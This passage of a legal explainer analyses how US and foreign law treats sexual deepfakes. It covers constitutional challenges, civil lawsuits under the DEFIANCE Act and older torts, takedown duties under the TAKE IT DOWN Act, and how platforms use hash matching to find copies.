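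In October 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld the law, with two of the seven justices dissenting. It refused to recognise a new category of unprotected speech, but declined to apply strict scrutiny. According to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law journal's commentary site, the majority saw the law as a rule about how people obtain and share images, not about nudity, and regarded the neighbour's sexual activities as a purely private matter. In the opinion, quoted in the Daily Herald, the court called the law "a privacy regulation" and compared it with rules protecting medical records.

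Cato Institute's *Austin v. Illinois* (2020), a brief asking the US Supreme Court to take the case, argues that the majority used too lenient a test. It emphasizes that Austin was responding to an attack on her reputation and that the photos were her evidence. A petition also asked the Court to rule that such laws must require specific intent to cause harm. The Court declined to hear the case.

Vermont's highest court did apply strict scrutiny. Rebekah VanBuren had allegedly used a man's Facebook account to expose nude pictures that another woman had sent him. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, quotes the court's explanation that such speech can cause severe harm and, because it is purely private, has "low constitutional significance." To keep the law narrow, the court read into it a requirement that the person pictured could reasonably expect privacy. The prosecution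 failed on that requirement. *Vermont v. VanBuren* (2018) records that the state had agreed the woman and the man were not in a relationship when she sent the pictures, and that it had no other evidence that she could expect him to keep them private.

The Minnesota Court of Appeals struck down the state's law because it did not require intent to harm and could punish people who were only negligent about consent. The Minnesota Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *State v. Casillas* in December 2020. The court accepted that the law covers more than obscenity but held that it survives strict scrutiny.

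Negligence standards have looked more vulnerable since 2023, when the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors in threat cases must show that the speaker was at least reckless about whether others would take his words as threats. The ruling did not concern intimate images, but a defendant could argue that "should have known" is too low a standard for them too. The TAKE IT DOWN Act is less open to this challenge because it requires knowing publication, although a person can be guilty under it without foreseeing any harm.

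### When the picture reveals nothing true

A leaked nude, like a leaked medical record, reveals to strangers something true that the person had kept private. A fake nude is more like a forged medical record, which may be damaging but reveals nothing about the patient's health. The state rulings therefore support laws against deepfakes less directly than they appear to.

Defamation is the most natural alternative. A realistic fake implies that the coworker posed nude or had sex on camera, and people who believe it may think less of her. But if the man prints "AI-generated" across the picture, he makes no false claim, and the three friends in version 2 may already know that it is fake. Defamation also misses much of what is wrong with these pictures, because a woman whose colleagues all know the picture is fake still has to sit in meetings with people who have seen it.

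Fraud is a worse fit, because it involves deceiving someone to gain something such as money, and the man on the forum gains nothing of that kind. The government also can't punish a statement merely for being false. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals, and the justices rejected the idea that any lie may be punished simply because it is a lie. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's harm requirement helps here because it ties the crime to an injury.

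Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a policy group that supported the Act before it passed, points to two categories of unprotected speech, obscenity and speech integral to crime. Obscenity could cover some explicit fakes, but not a plain nude, and it doesn't depend on whether the woman consented. Speech integral to crime covers a fake that someone uses to extort money, but the argument is circular when the only crime is publishing the fake.

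Sexual autonomy comes closest to explaining why what the man did is wrong. On this view, the coworker has the right to decide whether to appear before other people in a sexual way, and he has taken that decision from her even if nobody is deceived, so labeling the image as fake does not solve the problem. The Illinois court quoted the law professor Mary Anne Franks, who says sharing real images is wrong because it exposes someone's body against her will, not because nudity is shameful. A supporter can extend her point to fakes, because viewers treat the body as the coworker's.

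The sexual autonomy argument needs a limit, because a crude drawing or an erotic story about a real person also uses her sexually without permission, and few people want to imprison authors for writing such stories. The requirement that a picture look real provides one. No Supreme Court decision treats sexual autonomy as a reason to punish speech, so a court would probably consider it as a compelling interest under strict scrutiny rather than recognize a new category of unprotected speech.

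#### The dispute among scholars

Some supporters think strict scrutiny is the wrong test. *When Free Speech and Privacy Collide*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, calls it a poor fit for laws on nonconsensual pornography and says the courts themselves may be a hurdle for victims. Supporters can also argue that these images silence people. Molly Kelley, one of the women in the Minneapolis case, now avoids social media, so restricting a man's images may protect the speech of the women he targets.

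Critics can answer that a labelled fake reveals no secret and makes no false claim, so the only harm left is the distress it causes. The Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to let distress alone justify punishing speech. It protected a magazine's crude sexual parody of the preacher Jerry Falwell in 1988 and hateful picketing near a soldier's funeral in 2011. FIRE, a free speech group, compares the TAKE IT DOWN Act with two earlier federal laws meant to protect children, which the Supreme Court objected to because their broad wording covered lawful speech.

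The criticism is strongest when the target is famous. Falwell was a public figure, and the Court protected the picketers mainly because their signs addressed matters of public concern. A fake nude of an office worker contributes nothing to public debate, and the courts that upheld the state laws gave less weight to purely private speech. A prosecution for version 3 would therefore be easier to defend than one for a fake of a senator.

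### Satire and news

The federal crime has no express exception for satire or journalism, so defendants must rely mainly on the requirement that the picture does not depict a matter of public concern. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court uses that phrase for speech about any political, social or other concern to the community, or about a subject of legitimate news interest. A realistic sexual fake of a politician might qualify if it made a political point, but it is uncertain how a court would decide.

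The man in version 3 could not make his coworker's body a public matter by writing an angry post about their employer. A newspaper could report on the incident, since sexual deepfakes at a local company are newsworthy, but printing the picture would be risky. The test concerns what the image depicts, and readers can follow the story without seeing it.

Other exceptions protect people who share an image in good faith, for instance as evidence in a lawsuit or to report unlawful content. One covers disclosures reasonably intended to help the person shown. It would protect a friend who found the fake online and sent the coworker a copy to warn her.

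Satire has caused more trouble for laws on political deepfakes. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a federal judge struck down a California election law because it covered "even constitutional deepfakes". AEI's *Regulating Political Deepfakes* reports that a judge in Hawaii struck down a similar law, partly because opponents could answer a false video with more speech. More speech works badly against sexual images. A candidate can post a recording of what he really said, but the coworker cannot undo a nude by saying that it is fake, and saying so may lead more people to look for it.

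### Rulings in 2025 and 2026

The first conviction under the TAKE IT DOWN Act's provision on fakes of adults came from a guilty plea, so no jury had to weigh the defendant's intent and these arguments were not tested. Court Watch's *The Rabbit Hole* (2026) reports that the defendant, in southern Ohio, had uploaded manipulated images of a woman and her mother to an adult website.

In October 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court considered the case of a teenager accused of using AI to make three classmates appear nude. The court based its ruling on the wording of the state's older child pornography law, which didn't ban deepfakes, and not on the First Amendment (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Colorado Child Porn Law Didn't Ban Deepfake Porn Until Recent Amendments*, 2025). Legislators had already amended the law, but too late for that case.

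An August 2026 ruling matters more for any future American law against making or keeping these images. In *United States v. Anderegg*, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, held that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-generated sexual images of children at home if they depict no particular child. PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally* (2026) notes that the unanimous panel relied on existing Supreme Court precedent. The ruling concerned only the possession charge.

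A man who keeps a sexual deepfake of his coworker would cite *Anderegg*, since the Supreme Court's protection for possessing obscene material at home applies to pictures of adults too. Prosecutors would answer that his picture shows a real woman who never agreed to it. That difference is substantial, but no Supreme Court decision establishes that it is enough to remove the protection. A federal law against creating these images, like England's, would therefore face a harder constitutional challenge than the existing law against publishing them.

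Minnesota's ban on nudification services is a civil law, but xAI's challenge to it raises the same questions about consent and knowledge, since the ban applies regardless of either. A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) explained that a company can be liable even if it tried to prevent the image. Klasfeld (2026) reports in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* that the federal Justice Department supported the challenge. In September the trial judge refused to block the ban, which had been in force since 1 August, and left the First Amendment claim for later.

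On 2 October, less than a month after the state's victory, the Eighth Circuit stopped Minnesota from enforcing the ban while xAI pursues its case, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was a single sentence without reasons (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026), so it is unclear which of xAI's arguments persuaded the judges. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) argues that because xAI wants to strike down the whole statute, it must show that the law's unconstitutional uses outweigh its legitimate ones.

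Kosseff expects the appeal to clarify what a company must know before a state can hold it liable for its users' images. If Minnesota loses on that point, legislators could add a knowledge requirement and an exception for consent. Such a ruling would pose little threat to the TAKE IT DOWN Act's criminal provision, because prosecutors must already prove that the defendant knowingly published the image and that the person in it did not consent.

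## Suing for damages and court orders

A prosecutor can ask a court to punish the man in the coworker example, but the woman may care more about compensation and an order making him delete the picture. She will usually have to sue him to get those. In the United States, she has a federal claim that Congress wrote with real photographs in mind and several older claims that courts developed for other wrongs. Some states have added a claim specifically for deepfakes.

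### The federal claim for leaked images

The first federal right to sue over leaked intimate images took effect on 1 October 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Civil Action for Disclosure of Intimate Images* (2022). The statute, 15 U.S.C. 6851, lets a person sue someone who disclosed an intimate image of her while knowing that she had not consented or recklessly disregarding whether she had. She can recover either her actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus legal costs. The fixed sum matters to an office worker who has lost no wages but may be severely distressed.

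She still has to prove that he disclosed the image. In a 2025 case before the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama, the defendant accepted that a video was an intimate depiction of the plaintiff but denied showing it to anyone, so the judge had to decide whether the defendant had. The man in version 1 of the coworker example keeps the nude image to himself, so he would have a defence even if the statute covered fakes.

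Whether the law covers deepfakes is unsettled. The image must show body parts "of an identifiable individual". The coworker's lawyer could argue that a realistic nude appears to any viewer to show her body, while the man's lawyer would say that the software invented the body parts. Rulings on real recordings don't resolve this. In *Jane Doe v. Nabil Alame*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, the plaintiff was identifiable because her face was clearly visible, and nobody needed to ask whose body it was.

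At least one family has used the statute against a fake. WPG Talk Radio reports that a teenage girl in Westfield, New Jersey, and her family sued over AI nudes allegedly made by a 15-year-old boy, after police confirmed he would face no criminal charges. They asked for $150,000 per image. A court order barred the boy from viewing or sharing the pictures and from deleting data on his phone. Such an order protects the plaintiff and the evidence during the case, but it doesn't decide whether the statute covers forgeries.

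### Where the older claims fail

The table shows how four older claims would probably work for the coworker. State law varies, so each entry is only a rough guide.

| Claim | He keeps the picture | He sends it to three friends who know it is fake | He posts it and it looks real | He posts it with a clear "AI-generated" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation | Fails | Probably fails | Good | Probably fails |
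| False light | Fails | Fails | Good, in states that allow it | Probably fails |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Doubtful | Possible | Fairly good | Possible |
| Appropriation of likeness | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful unless he profits | Doubtful unless he profits |

Defamation requires a false claim to reach other people, so it suits version 3, in which the man posts the image with her name. Many states presume that a false claim of sexual misconduct causes harm. But in several states she has only one year to sue, and the year usually starts when he posts the image, not when she finds it.

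A false light claim concerns offence and distress more than reputation. It requires publicity, which normally means the image reached the public at large, so sharing it in a chat with three friends is not enough. Texas, Florida and Minnesota do not recognise the claim.

Intentional infliction of emotional distress does not depend on anyone believing the picture, so labelling it as fake is no defence. But the woman pictured must show that the man's behaviour was outrageous, that he intended to cause her severe distress or was reckless about causing it, and that she suffered it. Judges set a high bar for both the behaviour and the distress. A man who hid the picture will also argue that he did everything he could to stop her finding out. The Supreme Court's free speech rulings limit this claim mainly for public figures and matters of public concern, so they should be less of an obstacle for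 an office worker.

Appropriation means using someone's name or likeness for one's own benefit. A lawyer could argue that sexual pleasure is a benefit, but many states require a commercial one. A related claim, for publicising private facts, fails because the picture reveals no fact about the person depicted.

### State claims written for deepfakes

In California, a person depicted in a sexually explicit fake can sue someone who created and intentionally disclosed it, if the creator knew or reasonably should have known that the person did not consent. A disclaimer on the image is not a defence. The plaintiff can ask for statutory damages instead of proving losses, and since January 2026 the maximum has been $50,000, or $250,000 if the creator acted with malice.

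Minnesota created its own claim in 2023. A court there can order the defendant to pay the depicted person a penalty of up to $100,000 on top of compensation for her losses. But she must show that he disseminated the image, so the claim did not help the women in Minneapolis.

### What the DEFIANCE Act would change

The DEFIANCE Act would amend the 2022 federal statute to cover forgeries expressly. Under the text from the U.S. Congress, a depicted person could sue anyone who knowingly did any of the following without her consent:

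- produced the forgery, or possessed it, intending to disclose it
- disclosed it
- solicited and received it
- produced it with no plan to disclose it, if he knew or recklessly disregarded that producing it harmed her or was reasonably likely to

In every case he must have known that she did not consent, or recklessly disregarded it.

The last item could cover version 1, which neither the TAKE IT DOWN Act nor the NO FAKES Act covers. The man would argue that a picture nobody else was meant to see was unlikely to harm her. The bill's findings partly support him, because they describe profound harm when someone makes a forgery "with intent to disclose", discloses it or obtains it. But they also state that being depicted against one's will can itself be destabilising, which helps her. A court could rule for either of them, and she might have a stronger case if he had left the file where others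 could find it.

In version 2, the man would be liable for sending the image to his three friends. A friend who had asked for it could be liable too, but not one who only received and kept it. Version 3 is the easiest case. Version 4, the see-through swimsuit, would probably fall outside the bill, which still requires uncovered body parts.

A successful plaintiff could recover $150,000, or $250,000 if the conduct was related to sexual assault, stalking or harassment by the defendant, or directly caused someone else to do those things. She could instead choose to recover her actual losses and the defendant's profits. For the profits, she would need to prove only his gross revenue, and he would have to prove any expenses to be deducted. The court could also award legal fees and punitive damages, and order him to delete the image.

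She would have ten years to sue, starting when she reasonably discovered the violation or turned 18, whichever came later. For someone who finds an old image on a partner's computer, that is far more practical than a one-year defamation deadline. The court could let her use a pseudonym and keep the image in its custody, so that the lawsuit would not expose it to more people.

#### Platforms

Supporters say the bill would target the people who make and spread the images, not the platforms that carry them. Semblen quotes the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy group, making this argument in *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a page tracking where members of Congress stand. Senator Cynthia Lummis objected to an earlier version in June 2024 because she feared a flood of lawsuits against platforms that were trying in good faith to remove deepfakes.

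The bill does not expressly exempt platforms, and "any person" can include a company. Platforms would rely mainly on Section 230, which the bill preserves by stating that it does not "impair, supersede, or limit" other federal law. They could also argue that they did not knowingly disclose a particular forgery. Lummis's worry therefore seems overstated for ordinary hosting, though a company whose own chatbot made the picture would have a weaker defence.

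### Why the House has not voted

The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on 13 January 2026, amid what Bloomberg Law's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026) calls a widening uproar over images on X. The House received it the same day but had not voted on it as of 2 December. A separate House version has been in the Judiciary Committee since May 2025, according to YAC News' *GOP Trump loyalists stall House bill on AI-generated rape media* (2026).

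The bill seems to have little open opposition. Semblen found no member of Congress on record against it, although it also found no stated position for 525 of the 533 members. Garcia, in *Paris Hilton joins forces with AOC to push for new law*, reported in January that House Speaker Mike Johnson supported it. OpenAI and the digital rights group Fight for the Future want the House to pass it. Fight for the Future's campaign page, *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, presents the bill as a way to help victims without censoring online speech.

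Republican leaders may be delaying the bill because they do not want to give a victory to Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the Democrat who leads it in the House and may run for president in 2028. Four people working on the bill told Politico this, according to Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026). In Raw Story's *AOC floats wild theory why Mike Johnson is stonewalling 'deepfakes' bill* (2026), Ocasio-Cortez makes a similar claim, saying her team has been told that other bills could not move under either party's leaders because of her name.

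Jim Jordan, the Republican who chairs the Judiciary Committee, called the bill very important and said he was discussing it with its lead Republican sponsor, Laurel Lee. He gave no timetable. There may be a disagreement about the text, but he did not describe one. The political explanation fits better with the absence of public objections, and Lee said that political considerations should not stop a vote. But that explanation comes from supporters of the bill, most of them anonymous, who have an interest in embarrassing the leadership.

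CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) reports that Hilton, who says more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, returned to the Capitol on 17 November to ask for a House vote. The Senate's bill is at the House desk, so leaders could bring it to the floor without a committee vote. If the House passed it unchanged, it would go straight to the president. If the House does nothing before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill dies. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, and the Senate would have to pass it a third time.

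### What a lawsuit might be worth

Aikey (2026) argues that removing images is not enough and that the DEFIANCE Act would fill the gap with a right to sue. But a right to $150,000 is worth much less than $150,000. The woman has to find out who made the picture, win her case and then collect the money. A rough estimate of what she can expect is:

damages × chance of identifying him × chance of winning × share she can collect − costs

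The numbers in the next table are invented to illustrate how the calculation works. In the first case, an anonymous user posted the image. The victim spends $10,000 trying to trace him and, if she succeeds, another $40,000 on the lawsuit. In the second case, her coworker has admitted making and sharing the image, and he has a salary and some savings.

| | Anonymous poster | Known coworker |
|---|---|---|
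| Damages | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Chance of identifying him | 50% | 100% |
| Chance of winning after that | 60% | 80% |
| Share of the judgment she can collect | 20% | 40% |
| Expected damages | $9,000 | $48,000 |
| Expected repayment of her legal costs | $3,000 | $12,800 |
| Expected spending | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Expected result | Loss of $18,000 | Gain of $20,800 |

Even if damages were raised to $250,000, she would still have an expected loss of $12,000 from suing the anonymous poster. She would break even at $450,000. A better chance of identifying him would help more, but that depends on internet companies' records and on courts' willingness to unmask users.

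Even the second case might not attract a lawyer who is paid only if the woman wins. A lawyer who took a third of the damages and kept any legal costs the court awarded could expect $28,800 for work worth $40,000. The woman would then need savings to bring a case that is, by this calculation, worth bringing.

Collecting the money is often the hardest part of a lawsuit. Under the main federal limit on wage garnishment, a defendant who takes home $800 a week would usually lose no more than $200 of it. At that rate, a $150,000 award would take more than 14 years to pay, even without interest. Home insurance rarely covers deliberate wrongdoing. In 2023 a Texas jury awarded $1.2 billion to a woman whose former boyfriend had spread real intimate images of her, but her lawyer said she was unlikely to recover it.

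The calculation leaves out some reasons to sue. A known defendant may settle early to avoid publicity, which saves both sides money. The victim may also care more about an order to delete the image than about damages. These benefits mostly depend on knowing who the defendant is, so the DEFIANCE Act would probably help women targeted by colleagues or former partners more than women targeted by strangers online.

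### When a public body brings the case

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can bring a civil case itself. Someone whose intimate image, including an altered one, appears online without her consent can complain to the Commissioner for free. The Commissioner can order the person who posted the image to remove it and can ask a court to impose a penalty.

In September 2025, Australia's Federal Court ordered Anthony Rotondo to pay A$343,500, plus the Commissioner's costs, for posting deepfakes of prominent Australian women on MrDeepFakes. The Commissioner had asked for up to A$450,000. When the regulator told him to remove the images, Rotondo replied that he did not live in Australia and that the notice meant nothing to him. He later disobeyed a court order, and the court fined him A$25,000 for contempt.

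The women did not have to hire lawyers or risk paying Rotondo's legal costs. But the penalty goes to the government, so they would need a separate claim for compensation. The case took about two years, and the regulator decides which complaints to take to court. An office worker might wait a long time for a case like this one, in which the victims were well known and the defendant openly defied the regulator. Australia's approach would help her most if all she needed was a removal order.

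In British Columbia, a person depicted in an intimate image, including an altered one, can apply online to a tribunal for an order to delete it. She still has to pursue the case herself, but she usually does not need a lawyer, and a quick order costs much less than a full trial.

#### Denmark's likeness right

In 2025, Denmark's government proposed amending copyright law to give people the right to object when someone makes a realistic digital imitation of their appearance or voice available to the public without consent. The right would last until 50 years after the person's death, with exceptions for satire and parody. The amendment needed parliament's approval and was planned to take effect on 31 March 2026.

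Like the NO FAKES Act, the proposal would protect an office worker's likeness as well as an actor's, but only against public release. It could therefore cover version 4 if the man posted the swimsuit picture, but not version 1. The worker would still have to enforce the right herself.

### Protective orders

Some women victimised by a partner with deepfakes need him to stay away more than they need money. Rosen (2025), in *Deepfakes and Intimate Partner Violence*, describes people using sexual deepfakes to victimise partners as well as strangers. An American court can issue a protective order barring a violent or threatening partner from contacting a woman or coming near her. Getting an order is usually faster and cheaper than suing, and breaking one is normally a crime, so she can call the police if he does.

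Domestic violence orders generally require a family, household or dating relationship, so the coworker would need a harassment or stalking order instead. Many states require repeated conduct or a credible threat of violence for those orders, so one picture sent to three friends may not be enough. She would have a stronger case if he also sent her messages about it or threatened to post it. In Version 1, an order is difficult to get unless he has done something else to frighten her, although one of the women in Minneapolis obtained a restraining order.

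Judges can forbid contact more easily than speech. Once a court has found a particular image unlawful, an order not to repost it is fairly safe under the First Amendment, but a broad ban on mentioning the victim could violate it. A protective order also binds only the person it names, so it will not stop a stranger who already has a copy.

### Employers and schools

An employer may be a more useful defendant than the harasser, because it can act quickly and probably pay. Under Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, an employer with at least 15 workers can be liable if it knew or should have known that one worker was sexually harassing another and failed to take reasonable steps to stop it. The harassment must be severe or pervasive enough to change the victim's working conditions.

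In *Okonowsky v. Garland* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that posts made outside the workplace can support a claim against an employer, and revived a prison psychologist's claim over a colleague's sexually offensive Instagram posts about her. The coworker could use that reasoning in version 2 if the three friends worked in the same office, or in version 3 if colleagues saw the post. In version 1, her employer could hardly be at fault for a picture it did not know about, but once she reported it, the employer would have to consider whether she could reasonably be expected to keep working beside him.

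Title VII caps compensatory and punitive damages at $50,000 to $300,000, depending on the employer's size. An employee must also file a complaint with a government agency before suing, usually within 180 or 300 days, which is much shorter than the ten years in the DEFIANCE Act.

Title IX bans sex discrimination in schools and universities that receive federal money. A student who sues the school over harassment by another student must show that the school actually knew about it and responded with deliberate indifference. The harassment must also be severe, pervasive and objectively offensive, and happen in a setting the school controls. A university that ignores fakes circulating in a class group chat is therefore at greater risk of liability than one that investigates and makes a poor decision. A teacher whose students make a fake of her would usually rely on her rights as an employee instead.

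## Getting images removed from platforms

A lawsuit can take years, and the picture may stay online the whole time. Most people who contact the UK's Revenge Porn Helpline want the images removed so that they can forget about them, and do not want to go to the police, according to its manager in Forensic Focus' *Sophie Mortimer, Revenge Porn Helpline Manager, SWGfL*. In the United States, section 3 of the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required covered platforms to remove such images on request since 19 May 2026.

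### Making a request

In version 3 of the coworker example, the man posts the nude image on a public forum with the woman's name. She can ask the forum to remove it, or authorise a lawyer or friend to ask for her. A friend who reports the picture without her permission has not made a valid request, though the forum may still remove it under its own rules. Under the text from the U.S. Congress, the request must be in writing and include:

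- her physical or electronic signature, or that of the person acting for her
- enough information to identify and find the picture, such as the address of the post
- a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the picture is not consensual, with any relevant information that would help the platform decide
- contact details

The Act does not require a person requesting removal to show who made the picture, what the maker intended or how it caused harm. It does not require a police report or an identity document either. According to the FTC's guidance for businesses, people don't need an account with the platform to file a request. The guidance also suggests letting them file one directly from the photo or video.

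The platform must remove the picture as soon as possible, and no later than 48 hours after it receives a valid request. If the man posts it at 9 a.m. on Monday and she finds and reports it at 6 p.m. on Tuesday, the platform has until 6 p.m. on Thursday, 81 hours after he posted it. Online content peaks within about 30 hours, according to *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), so many of the people who will see the picture may have seen it by then. Any court would still take far longer.

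The platform must also make "reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical ...". Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's update, notes that the meaning of "reasonable efforts" is unclear. A cropped copy is also arguably not "identical". "Known" might cover only copies the platform has already noticed, but the FTC tells platforms that they must look for duplicates and that the person pictured does not have to report each one.

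Section 3 does not clearly require a platform to stop someone from uploading the same picture again later. The FTC only asks companies to consider technology that would prevent re-uploads. If the picture reappears, the person depicted may have to find it and send another request.

### Which services must comply

A website or app that serves the public is a covered platform if it primarily provides a forum for users' content, including messages, videos and images, or if it publishes, hosts or makes available nonconsensual intimate images in the regular course of its business. The Act excludes broadband providers, email, and services that mostly offer content they have selected themselves, such as a news site with a comments section. That last exclusion does not apply to a site whose business is nonconsensual intimate images.

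| Where the picture is | Covered? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Email | No | Congress excluded it by name |
| Private messaging app | Yes, according to the FTC | A message to three friends may not count as "published" |
| End-to-end encrypted chat | Probably the same as other messaging | The provider cannot see or search the messages |
| Search engine | Probably not | It mainly links to other people's sites |
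| Public file-sharing site | Probably | It may argue that it offers storage, not a forum |
| Private cloud folder | Doubtful | A folder with no audience is hardly a forum |
| Employer's internal network | Probably not | It does not serve the public |
| Foreign forum | Yes, if it otherwise qualifies | The FTC may be unable to make it pay |

The duty can do little in Version 2, in which the man sends the image to three friends in a private chat. The woman is not in the chat, so one of the friends would have to tell her about the picture and help her identify the message. If the chat is end-to-end encrypted, only the participants' devices can decode the messages. The provider could act on a copy that the friend forwarded and suspend the man's account, but it could not look for the picture in other chats. Removing the message also may not delete copies that the friends have saved on their phones.

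A colleague who looks up a victim's name may find the picture through a search engine. The FTC sent reminders about the Act to both Alphabet and Microsoft, but each company also runs services that clearly host users' content, so the letters do not show that the Act covers Google Search or Bing. Both search engines have their own procedures for removing such results, but the picture stays on the site that hosts it.

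Foreign forums and sites that trade in these images are the least likely to cooperate. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, published three months before the removal duty took effect, describes one forum that had no formal way to request removal and, as far as the researchers could tell, honoured neither copyright notices nor TAKE IT DOWN requests. A second forum published a contact for complaints and kept a growing list of people and publishers who had asked it not to host their material. 4chan, an anonymous message board, explained how to submit both kinds of request, though the study calls its compliance "tricky".

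### Does the duty cover fakes?

Section 3 never mentions digital forgeries, so a platform could argue that it has to remove only real images. Section 4 weakens that argument because it defines "digital forgery" for the removal provisions. The criminal provisions already have their own definition of the term, so Congress had little reason to define it again unless it expected the removal duty to cover forgeries.

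The FTC tells the public that the law applies to real images, digitally altered images and deepfakes. The agency will enforce the duty on that basis, but since 2024 federal courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. A large company is unlikely to challenge the FTC's reading in court, because it would have to argue publicly for the freedom to keep fake nudes of women online. A site that specialises in them might, because it has less reputation to lose.

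The duty does not cover every image that might humiliate the woman. Version 4, which shows her in a see-through swimsuit, probably isn't an intimate visual depiction, so a platform could leave it online without breaking the Act.

### What the FTC has done so far

Shortly before the deadline, the FTC's chairman reminded 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok, Reddit, Discord and X, of their obligations. On 20 May, the day after enforcement began, the agency warned 12 companies offering nudify tools that they appeared to have no process for requesting removal (FTC, 2026).

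The template for the letters, which were not formal findings, gives each company 48 hours to contact the FTC about its plan to comply (FTC, 2026). It also mentions a 2018 case in which the agency treated disclosing intimate images and personal information without consent as a violation of general consumer protection law. The FTC could therefore act against some of the worst sites even without the new Act.

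Section 3 fits nudify tools poorly because it covers images "published on the covered platform", and an image shown only to the tool's user has arguably not been published. The FTC has a stronger case against tools with public galleries, but a removal process would help only people who knew their pictures were on the site.

If a platform ignores a removal request, the person depicted can complain to the FTC at TakeItDown.ftc.gov, though the agency cannot take the image down itself. The FTC asks which platform is involved, where the image is and what happened after the request. One complaint can cover up to five images on the same platform.

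By early December 2026, the FTC did not appear to have brought any case against a platform under section 3. In October it sued a company that had allegedly misled victims of sextortion (blackmail over intimate images) by promising to identify the criminals and end the attacks. The FTC (2026) reports that a federal court temporarily halted the company's activities. That case did not concern a platform's failure to remove an image. The agency also scheduled an information event for librarians, *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (FTC, 2026), for December.

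Without any cases, nobody knows how a court would interpret the duty or how often the FTC will seek a penalty. The lack of cases does not prove that the FTC is neglecting the law, because six months is a short time for a federal investigation.

The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per violation. Under the FTC Act, each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a platform that removed one picture a week late could owe up to $371,616. That might close a small forum, but it would matter little to a large company unless the FTC counted hundreds of ignored requests. To collect a penalty, the FTC must also show that the company knew, or should be taken to have known, that its conduct was unlawful. The reminder letters will make it harder for companies to claim they didn't know.

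None of this money goes to the woman. Section 3 gives her no right to sue a platform that ignores her, and Section 230 would be an obstacle to most other claims over a picture a user posted.

### How platforms find copies

A platform with millions of pictures cannot have people look through all of them for copies of one, so it uses hash matching, with one of two kinds of fingerprint. An exact fingerprint depends on every byte in the file. If someone crops the picture or changes one pixel, the new file gets a completely different fingerprint and the platform misses it. Saving the picture in another format usually has the same effect.

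A perceptual fingerprint records roughly what a picture looks like, so small changes to the picture make little difference to it. A simple method divides the picture into blocks and writes 1 for each block that is brighter than the picture's average and 0 for every other block. The table applies this method to invented pictures with nine blocks, on a brightness scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white).

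| Picture | Brightness of the nine blocks | Fingerprint | Digits that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nude image she reported | 200, 190, 60, 180, 90, 50, 170, 80, 40 | 110100100 | – |
| Brightened copy | 210, 200, 70, 190, 100, 60, 180, 90, 50 | 110100100 | 0 |
| Slightly cropped copy | 195, 140, 55, 175, 88, 45, 90, 65, 40 | 110100000 | 1 |
| New nude made from the same photo | 60, 70, 190, 180, 200, 70, 50, 160, 90 | 001110010 | 6 |

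The average brightness of the original is about 118, so its first two blocks get a 1 and its third gets a 0. Brightening every block by 10 also raises the average by 10, so the fingerprint stays the same. Cropping moves the contents of the blocks, and the seventh falls below the new average, which changes its digit from 1 to 0. If the platform accepts one different digit as a match, it catches both the brightened and the cropped copy.

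Real systems use longer fingerprints. PDQ, which Meta released in 2019, produces fingerprints of 256 ones and zeros, and platforms commonly treat two pictures as a match if their fingerprints differ in no more than about 31 places. A higher limit would catch copies with heavier edits but also flag more unrelated pictures. Someone who mirrors the picture, crops it tightly or adds a large border may still get past the filter.

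The new nude matches neither kind of fingerprint because the software has generated a different image from the same holiday photo, with the same woman in a new pose. The man can make this replacement within minutes of the platform removing the first. To catch it, a platform would need to recognise her face, which would mean scanning the faces of everyone else in users' pictures too. Hash matching therefore works better against leaked photos, which exist in limited numbers, than against synthetic ones.

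#### StopNCII

StopNCII is a voluntary programme for adults. A woman selects the picture on her own phone or computer, and the tool calculates a digital fingerprint of it there. According to the FTC, StopNCII shares only the fingerprint with participating platforms, which look for matches and block them. She can use the tool before anyone posts the picture, so it is particularly useful if someone has sent it to her with a threat.

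But she needs a copy of the picture, and in version 1 she may not know it exists. The women in the Minneapolis case had photographs of a computer screen, and a tilted photo with glare would probably not match the original file. StopNCII also does nothing on sites that have not joined, which are likely to include the ones that welcome these images.

### Fifty test images on X

Before Congress acted, whether a platform removed a victim's picture could depend on which form she used to report it. Li and colleagues tested this on X in 2024 with 50 realistic nude images of people who did not exist. They posted the images from ten accounts, then reported 25 under X's policy on nonconsensual nudity and the other 25 as copyright infringement under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the federal law on removing pirated material.

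| | Reported as nonconsensual nudity | Reported as copyright infringement |
|---|---|---|
| Images reported | 25 | 25 |
| Images removed within 21 days | 0 | 25 |
| Longest time to removal | – | 25 hours |
| Accounts temporarily suspended | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

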